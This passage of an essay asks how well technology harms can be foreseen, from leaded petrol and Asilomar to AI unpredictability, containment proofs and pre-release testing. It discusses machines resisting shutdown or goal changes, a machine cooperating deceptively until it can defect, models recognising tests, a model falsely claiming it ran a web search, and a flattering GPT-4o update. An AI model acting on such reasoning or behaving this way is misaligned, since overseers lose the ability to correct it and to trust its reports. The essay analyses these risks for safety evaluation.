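Their caution was reasonable, because another bomb calculation went badly wrong. In 1954 the American test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it added a great deal. Fallout reached people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had made an error in Merton's sense, even though they were experts in the same subject as the people who wrote the atmosphere report. A careful calculation can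 justify going ahead, but when everyone could die, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than the tiny risk it produces.

Biologists had a vaguer fear in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain kinds of experiment until they had assessed the dangers.

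In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They could not calculate the risks, so they recommended stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. These included more secure laboratories and, in some cases, bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They advised against doing a few experiments at all. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded in 1976. It began to relax them a few years later, after tests on mice and further experience suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria in 1982.

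No epidemic followed, but that alone does not show whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. The mouse tests are better evidence that the danger was small. The biologists did not know this in 1974, but they had chosen a precaution that was easy to reverse. If it was a mistake, it led to some months of delay and a few years of inconvenience. They had also made the problem easier by leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, where laboratory safety would not have been the main issue.

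| Technology | First specific warning | Before wide use? | First major restriction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Yes | 1970s | About 50 years |
| CFCs | 1974 | No | 1978 in the United States, 1987 worldwide | 4 to 13 years |
| Atomic bomb and the atmosphere | 1942 | Yes | None, after calculation | Not applicable |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Yes | 1974, voluntary | About a year |

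An early warning did not guarantee a quick response. The biologists who warned about the DNA experiments also controlled them and had not yet built an industry on them. Henderson had no such control, and the companies he warned were already selling the product. Four well-known cases cannot establish a rule, but they give some reason to ask who can act on a warning as well as who can make one. In the AI industry, the people best placed to notice a danger often work for a company that would lose money by stopping.

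### How often were old forecasts right?

Famous cases cannot show how well people usually forecast, because they are not a random sample. A fairer test is to take a complete list of old forecasts and score every one.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list for his 2002 article *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but that about 80 percent of those in computers and communications had.

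In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reported a more favorable result. They asked experts to rate forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, and judged the overall accuracy to be quite high. Again, forecasts about information technology were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects. Governments plan and pay for new military equipment decades ahead, which must make forecasting in this field easier.

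Kurzweil's record is worse. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a scale from true to false. They rated more than half plainly false and only about a quarter true or mostly true. In an earlier exercise, about two in five of his predictions for 2009 were judged correct. Some of his failed predictions were premature rather than absurd. For example, he expected people to talk to their computers more than they did in 2019.

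These studies mainly tested forecasts of whether an invention would exist or people would use it, not forecasts of its effects on society. Kurzweil's list mixed the two. A forecaster in 1967 could have correctly predicted portable telephones without foreseeing that they would change how teenagers sleep. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool did examine social forecasts in his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*, and found that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with an understanding of the market. But the telephone often had opposite effects. It helped companies manage offices in skyscrapers and also helped people move to the suburbs, so a forecaster who predicted only one of these would have been half right. Pool's result is also hard to generalise because he studied only one technology, and it had succeeded.

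A hit rate also leaves out the consequences that nobody thought of, which is a serious weakness for the claim about foreseeability. Someone who correctly predicted cheap refrigerators, air conditioning and spray cans in 1930 would have had a perfect score but missed the damage to the ozone layer.

### Warnings that people remember

Warnings seem more reliable than they were when we look only at the technologies that did harm. Suppose 100 new technologies appear and ten of them do serious harm. Experts warn about eight of those ten, but also about 45 of the 90 harmless ones. A historian who studies the ten disasters will find that experts warned of 80 percent of them, and may conclude that people should always listen. But only eight of the 53 warnings came true, so a similar new warning would have about a 15 percent chance of being right.

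Even a warning with a 15 percent record could be worth acting on if the harm is great and the precaution requires few resources. But it is a mistake to treat the warning as though it had the 80 percent record.

Knowing the outcome also changes people's memory of how likely it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of unfamiliar historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told an ending judged it to have been more likely from the start than those he told nothing, even when it was false. They also picked out different facts as important. Merton had noticed that people can also misstate their intentions after the fact, and gave the example of a rider who was thrown from his horse and declared that he was simply dismounting.

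The leaded petrol chapter shows how hard it is to judge warnings when they are made. Needleman and Gee compare the early assurances about lead with present-day claims that mobile phones are safe for children, and note that the European Environment Agency had warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 of a possible risk of head cancers. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization and published in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. The warnings about lead and mobile phones would have looked rather similar to a non-specialist in 2013.

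But false alarms may be rarer than critics suppose. For another chapter of the agency's 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question. This is evidence against the idea that regulators constantly raise alarms over nothing, though an unsettled case could still turn out to be a false alarm, and the report argues for precaution. The study also provides little evidence about the many warnings that no government acted on and nobody remembers.

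People can also forget correct warnings. *Ethyl lead gas history* criticizes American historians for long treating leaded petrol as a heroic invention, and a 1996 biographical article for barely mentioning the refinery deaths. Henderson's forecast deserves more credit than most, because he wrote it down beforehand and described how the harm would develop. A warning that "technology may have unforeseen effects" deserves very little credit, because it can never be wrong.

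### Is it worth trying to anticipate?

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems before they arise and use that knowledge to shape the technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defends it for AI but accepts that people are bad at predicting complex social events. It cites forecasts that algorithms would inevitably trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion and that AI-written text would by itself destroy democracy. The actual effects were much more complicated. Critics add that dramatic predictions repeat the companies' own marketing and distract people from harm that is already happening.

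The essay answers that researchers can ask what a plausible extension of today's systems would make more likely, given existing laws, companies and habits, instead of making unconditional predictions about how AI will change the world. For example, they can predict that an agent with access to a bank account will attract thieves without knowing when agents will become reliable. The essay calls the range of futures that people can reasonably analyse this way the "technological horizon".

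The essay's best example is discrimination by machine learning. Researchers showed early on that careless use of these programs would disadvantage minorities, and proposed ways to reduce the bias. The essay argues that their warning made the harm smaller than people might have feared from their work. This is a deliberate use of Merton's self-defeating prediction. The argument is plausible, but the essay does not compare places that heeded the warning with places that did not, and the harm would also be smaller than feared if the researchers had exaggerated the risk.

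The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a strong objection to conditional forecasts in *If and Then*, a 2007 article about nanotechnology. He complained that ethicists begin with "if this becomes possible" and soon discuss the consequences as though it were about to happen, which takes attention from more urgent problems. Careful wording does not fully solve this. A scenario that needs five steps, each 70 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 17 percent chance, but a reader who finds every step believable may remember the whole scenario as probable.

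Critics can also defend waiting for harm before acting. Andrews points out that courts and legislatures mostly do this, which at least gives them evidence and stops them wasting money on trivial dangers. He still finds this unsatisfying, and his own examples suggest that societies often catch a problem after a technology appears but before nearly everyone uses it. That is a more modest aim than foreseeing everything at the start, but it would have been enough for leaded petrol if someone independent had measured the lead in children's blood in the 1930s.

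Anticipating a harm is most useful when it could spread quickly or last a long time and an easy precaution is available. Both sides could agree to test the bank agent with small sums first. They would find it harder to agree about a machine far more capable than its makers, and the essay leaves open whether such a machine lies within the technological horizon.

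## Can people predict a mind that outthinks them?

Forecasters have often failed to foresee what a technology would do. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that certain predictions would fail however careful or well informed the forecaster was. If that is true of predictions about intelligent machines, better forecasting can't fully solve the problem. But each of their arguments proves less than people often think.

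### Tomorrow's discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against "historicism", his name for the belief that scholars can predict society's future from laws of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can do this.

He started from the premise that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who predicts the full content of a discovery has already made it. If someone in 1930 had predicted exactly how refrigerator gases would destroy ozone, that person would have made the discovery 44 years before Molina and Rowland did. So nobody can predict the history that depends on future knowledge.

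But people can often predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. A novelist who has not yet thought of an ending can still be fairly sure she will finish her book next year. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen to rents if a city stops building houses. Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx, one of Popper's main targets, described tendencies and did not claim they were inevitable. If so, Popper's argument does not refute Marx, and it would not refute the claim that fast machines tend to enrich their owners.

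The argument matters more when knowledge grows faster. Suppose new discoveries make forecasts worthless after ten years. If machines speed up science tenfold, as Amodei guesses they could in biology, ten years of discoveries will arrive in one, and forecasts will be useful for only one year. Forecasters might still see further ahead on things that change slowly, such as the age of a country's population.

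### The champion's next move

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. According to his account, reproduced in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but still has to think of the character's ideas.

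In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the same idea to the real future. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought people's models of the world would then stop working. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

The argument that people can't predict a mind that outthinks them is weaker for a machine that is only faster than they are, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". People could follow such a machine's reasoning if they had time, so the main problem is the delay before they can correct it. If a machine thinks better than people do, they may be unable to follow its reasoning no matter how much time they have.

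Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has made the argument more exact with examples from chess. If a novice could predict every move that the former world champion Garry Kasparov would make, she could play those moves herself and be at least as good as he was. Since she is not that good, she cannot predict them all.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this to games and problems too complicated for perfect play, and to people without a machine's help. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn the best moves, so a superintelligence could not surprise a careful player with a better one. With a machine's help, the novice could predict a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it, if the program always gives the same answer to the same position, but she would get each prediction only after the copy had finished computing the move.

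The novice can still predict who will win. Chess organisations rate players so that the difference between two ratings, *d*, gives the stronger player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Kasparov's highest rating was about 2,850. Against a novice rated 1,250, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 0.9999, so he would drop about one point in 10,000 games. The formula is less reliable for such a large gap, but he would still almost certainly win. If the novice had a 50% chance of guessing each of his moves, her chance of guessing all 40 of his moves in one game would be about one in a trillion.

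The result is much harder to predict when two players are nearly equal. Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that Kasparov beat IBM's chess computer 4–2 in 1996, and the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* record that he lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 the following year. A forecaster may therefore be sure that a superintelligence would defeat an unaided person but have little idea who would win if another superintelligence were defending that person.

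### Why surprise means different things

Arbital gives an example of how people can be sure of an outcome but unsure of the steps. A chess novice plays Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, assigns a probability to every move it might make. She then plays an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's moves. She assigns the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but she expects Deep Blue to beat her and RandomBlue to lose.

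A surprising move also means different things in the two games. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably calculated that the move is better than the ones she expected, and her position is worse than she thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. She can predict Deep Blue's result because she knows it picks moves to win.

Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. A friend drives him to the airport in a city he does not know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. To predict the arrival, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

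The prediction fails if he is wrong about what his friend wants. A chess champion playing his young niece may want her to win, and then the rating formula won't predict the result. His skill even makes her win more certain, because he can lose on purpose without her noticing.

Knowing the destination is also not enough to predict what happens on the way. The friend might knock down a cyclist while hurrying to the airport. This hardly matters in chess, where only the result is worth protecting. But when a machine acts in the world, many unintended consequences come from the route it takes. Wiener's factory owner could easily have predicted that his machines would make a great many bottles, but he needed to predict that he would go bankrupt.

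A machine's surroundings can limit the ways it can act. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she knows it will not knock the board over. The makers of an agent with an internet connection and a bank account can rule out much less.

### Does unpredictable mean unsafe?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as it is. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

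The proof shows only that people cannot predict every decision a superintelligence makes. Someone who is not superintelligent can still predict that it will answer "four" when asked for two plus two. Even if people could predict 99 percent of its decisions, it could outthink them in the remaining 1 percent. The proof also assumes that people have no machine to help them. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepts that people can do better than random guessing and can sometimes predict a system's overall behaviour.

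Several critics of Vinge were more hopeful about predicting what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom thought people could predict that it would spread through space, and that competing superintelligences would follow some rules of economics. He also suggested that the values of the people who built it would limit the kinds of world it might create. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions, since the laws of physics would exclude some possibilities. For example, even a superintelligence could not turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary chemicals.

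Physics also limits what a superintelligence can predict. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper. A superintelligence could not measure the ball's position precisely enough to predict its path any further, although anyone could predict that the ball will end up at the bottom. A superintelligence might therefore also cause consequences that it had not foreseen.

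Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" does not follow from his proof. The programmers of a chess computer can't predict its next move, but they can guarantee that the move will be legal, because the program chooses only from a list of legal moves. People can sometimes prove that a machine will never do a certain thing without knowing what it will do. Yampolskiy needs a different argument to show that they can't prove a machine will never cause harm, and he cites one from computer science.

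### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. If the checker outputs "stops", the program runs forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can be right about every program.

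Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used Turing's result to show that a perfect detector of harmful programs cannot exist either. Their proof has three steps:

1. Take any program, and build a larger one that first runs it in isolation and then, if it ever stops, does something harmful, such as deleting a hospital's records.
2. The larger program does harm only if the original program stops.
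3. A perfect harm detector could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

Deleting records is only an example. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others do not. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces a similar proof, with the behaviour of interest in place of the harmful act. Rice's theorem does not cover facts about the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check.

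Rice's theorem covers ordinary programs, such as a phone's calculator, as well as superintelligent ones, so the theorem alone gives no reason to think that intelligence makes a machine dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without any proof that the programs are absolutely safe.

The result also does not show that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that only prints "hello" and stops will clearly delete no records. But even tiny programs can be hard to predict, which Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate with the busy beaver problem. The problem is to find how much a program of a given size can write before it stops, and no general procedure solves it for every size. For programs with five internal states, the record since 1989 was a run of 47,176,870 steps before stopping. In 2016 it was still unknown whether about 40 others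 ever stop. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled them all and proved that no five-state program runs longer before stopping. The problem is far harder with six states, where one program found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping.

Engineers can also accept a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that returns a correct yes or no for every program. The compiler for Rust, the language used in the Bun port, rejects programs it cannot show to be free of certain memory mistakes, including some that would have worked. Programmers accept this and write their code in a form the compiler can check.

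Limiting a program's running time is another way around the theorem. If a program must stop after a million steps, a tester can run it that long on a given input and see what it does. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can check an arbitrary AI model. They therefore want engineers to design safety into a system from the start and guarantee that it always stops.

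If a program must stop within a time limit, testers can in principle check it by running it on every possible input, but there are often too many inputs to try. A language model that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible inputs. Even if every run stops within seconds, no company could try them all. Testers have to check a sample or find a proof that covers many inputs at once.

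Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that proofs of safety will help with superintelligence. Such proofs work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but people would want a superintelligence to work on problems like epidemics and poverty, which need a much more general machine. This is a reasonable worry about proving the whole machine safe, but engineers can sometimes check a small part that limits what the rest can do. For example, a hospital might let an AI system choose drug doses but deliver them through a pump that physically cannot exceed a safe amount. The engineers would need to understand only the pump to know that an overdose is impossible.

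The pump would not stop the system from persuading a nurse to give an injection by hand. Engineers can build a limit only for harm they have thought of and can define precisely. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that perfect rules against harm exist. In practice, writing those rules may be harder than checking them.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes whether Rice's theorem applies so widely. He finds that the theorem does not always make it impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is, for example, moral or contained, but he does not show that people can decide this. Fox also argues that an intelligent machine, as a physical device, could compute only what an ordinary computer could eventually compute. A superintelligence would therefore be no more able than people to write a perfect checker for the next machine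 it designed.

### Goals that many machines might share

People who do not know a machine's goal might still predict some of what it will do to reach it, just as a traveller will need money wherever she is going. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that intelligent machines with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

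Bostrom lists five such goals. A machine that exists next year can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing the goal, since a machine with a different goal would not pursue the present one. The other three are better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi could do so faster with more computers.

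A modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom describes a machine that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting to be more certain of the number, and acquire more equipment to do so. It would do this only if the extra checking had no downside and it had no better use for its time. Even a small downside would eventually make it stop.

Bostrom names other exceptions. A machine with reliable expert advice may not need to become more intelligent, and one that arrives late may find its rivals already hold all the resources. A machine might also change its own goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Where the thesis holds, it predicts only what kinds of things a machine will seek, not how the machine will get them. A superintelligence might acquire resources by a method nobody had imagined.

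In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of the thesis in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. As a simplified example, suppose a robot can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, that rises to 99 cases out of 100.

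The main objection is that nobody chooses a robot's goals at random. If its makers train it to prefer being off in 95 of every 100 cases when they ask, it will resist in only five, however many other outcomes there are. Turner later warned against treating the theorem as evidence about the systems companies train. The theorem also describes machines that choose perfectly, which no real system does.

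In his 2024 article *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that machines would have random desires. He calculated that they would tend to keep those desires, leave less to chance and give themselves more choices later, but he found no such general tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the results give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

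These objections work best against the claim that almost any intelligent machine would seek power. They are weaker against the narrower claim that machines would seek power if companies train them to finish long, difficult tasks. Such a machine may often do better with more computing power, more money and no interruptions, and its training may reward it for securing them. A chatbot that aims only to answer the present question has much less use for these. Predicting whether a machine would seek power therefore does require some knowledge of its goal, at least of how far into the future that goal extends.

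### How sure can anyone be of the goal?

Suppose a company is 90 percent sure that its machine has the goal it intended, and the machine has an 80 percent chance of achieving whatever goal it has. Leaving luck aside, the chance of the intended result is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If the company makes the machine capable enough to succeed 99 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 89 percent. More capability cannot raise that chance above 90 percent, and it also makes the machine more likely to achieve an unintended goal if it has one.

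To do better, the company has to learn more about the machine's goal, but watching it behave well isn't enough. Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperates with people as long as this helps it calculate more. It might behave exactly like a machine whose goal was to help people until it expected to calculate more digits without them, and then its behaviour would change at once.

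## How much do tests and forecasts reveal before release?

Good behaviour under observation cannot prove that a machine has the right goal, but it is most of the evidence a company has before release. In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers give an AI system tasks and questions and record what it can do and how it behaves. They can learn a lot about its common behaviour, much less about its rare behaviour, and almost nothing about behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

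### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect result in *n* tests is:

chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)^*n*

When a model passes all *n* of its tests, statisticians usually set the upper limit on its failure rate at the rate that would give a perfect result only 5 percent of the time. For large *n*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If people used the model a billion times a day, that rate would mean about 300,000 failures a day.

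The real number of daily failures might be far lower, but the tests can't show that. Testers would need about three billion tests without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day. They would also have to recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit after 10,000 tests doubles to 6 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what users will ask, so the limit doesn't cover uses the testers never imagined.

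How much this matters depends on how harmful each failure is. A company can tolerate 300,000 clumsy sentences a day, but even a single set of usable instructions for causing a plague could be unacceptable.

### Estimating what is too rare to see

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B looked as safe as Llama on single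 answers, but with 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to only 64 percent.

These small probabilities contain information about failures that no tester has yet seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that a model's answer to each question in a small test would show an unwanted behaviour. The highest chance in a set of questions usually rises as the set grows, and they found that it does so in a regular way. If *p* is the chance of the behaviour on the riskiest of *n* questions, then −ln *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

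For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions gets a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 questions gets one once in 1,000 tries. If *p* is the probability of a bad answer, −ln *p* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 questions, and the riskiest of those should get a bad answer about 2 percent of the time. A tester who had asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

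The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models with machine-written questions about dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Even forecasts that imprecise can be enough for a company to judge whether to expect a few failures or thousands. In a broader set of forecasts about the riskiest question, they underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power or avoid being switched off, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. That test used multiple-choice questions, though, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

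Jones and colleagues drew their test questions and their "deployment" questions from the same source. But real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. The largest deployment the researchers simulated had 500,000 questions, and a billion uses a day would be 2,000 times as many. They expect the pattern to continue at that scale, but nobody has checked.

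Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the small probabilities from fewer answers. They make an unsafe version of a model, collect its harmful answers, and calculate how likely the original model would have been to write each one. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write those answers, then the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates that low from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have had a 95 percent chance of showing no failures.

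They also found that rewording a question, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Testers can therefore infer little about one wording from a reassuring result for another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists nine recent studies of rare behaviour, including these two, and adds a method for testers who cannot see inside the model. The field is growing quickly, but testers generally have to define the unwanted behaviour before they can estimate how rare it is.

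### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to measure more ordinary faults, and to find new kinds, by simulating a release. It takes users' conversations with an older model and replaces the older model's last reply with one from the new model. AI graders then count the faults in the new replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks the forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations.

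OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test on about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the company registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. Across this and earlier models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, the forecast might have been 15, or just under 7.

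*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the fuller account by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is less favorable. When a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older tests. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change, an assumption that was hard to beat because many of the rates had hardly moved. The forecasts were closer than that assumption on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates had changed substantially, which are the ones a company most needs to know about.

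The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and tells the user that it ran a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. They also applied the method retrospectively to an earlier model and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they found in the period, so they could test the method's ability to reveal new kinds on only one case.

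OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit would occur nearly 5,000 times daily. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. GPT-5.2 classified almost 100 percent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones.

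An independent tester could use this method to roughly check a company's forecasts without seeing its users' messages. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private conversations with a public collection called WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Some measures of AI progress are easy to predict. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it forecast the model's average error in predicting the next word of a text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was very accurate. But most people care more about whether a model can write a working program or help someone make a poison, and those abilities have sometimes appeared abruptly.

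In an early example from 2020, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 80 percent of three-digit additions right, while the next largest, with about a thirteenth as many adjustable numbers, got less than 10 percent. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

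Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps often came from the way researchers had scored the answers. If a model has to get *L* symbols right in a row, and gets each right with probability *p*, its chance of a perfect answer is:

chance of a perfect answer = *p*^*L*

If a model's chance of getting each symbol right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its chance of getting a ten-symbol answer entirely right goes from 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent. A researcher who gives marks only for perfect answers sees almost no progress and then a leap, even though the share of correct symbols rose steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting correct symbols, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also made simple image-recognition networks appear to gain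 abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsher score.

This was a good answer to the claim that something mysterious happens inside large models, but it is less reassuring to anyone deciding on a release, because users often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer goes to the wrong account even if nine of the ten digits in the account number are correct. Similarly, an agent that must complete 100 steps without a mistake succeeds 0.6 percent of the time when each step is 95 percent reliable, 37 percent at 99 percent, and 90 percent at 99.9 percent. A few small improvements in per-step reliability can therefore turn an agent that almost never finishes a cyberattack into one that usually does.

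A tester who measures the steps can foresee this, and since 2023 researchers have predicted some apparently sudden abilities from smaller models, though not reliably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined earlier results and found that improvement on particular tasks followed the simple, predictable pattern in only 39 percent of cases. In the others, performance jumped, stalled or got worse as models improved on average. The dispute has therefore narrowed. Many of the jumps came from the scoring, but a forecaster still has to know which task to measure, and performance on that task may not improve as smoothly as the average.

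### The update that users liked

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users, but it had passed most of its tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it then seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

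Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, but none specifically reported flattery. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its written rules discouraged it, but its release process didn't test for it. Managers had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good scores and happy users, and they chose to release the model.

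Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to like replies that take their side, so the trial with users could not have settled the question. A trial with ten times as many people would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, encouraging their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The correction was therefore complete four or five days after the release, which is quick for a consumer product, but people had a great many conversations with the model in that time.

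This consequence was unintended, but it is hard to call it unforeseen, because people at OpenAI had named the general risk and noticed that something was wrong with this model. They lacked a measurement that connected the risk to what they had noticed. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when other test results looked good.

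### The break-in at Hugging Face

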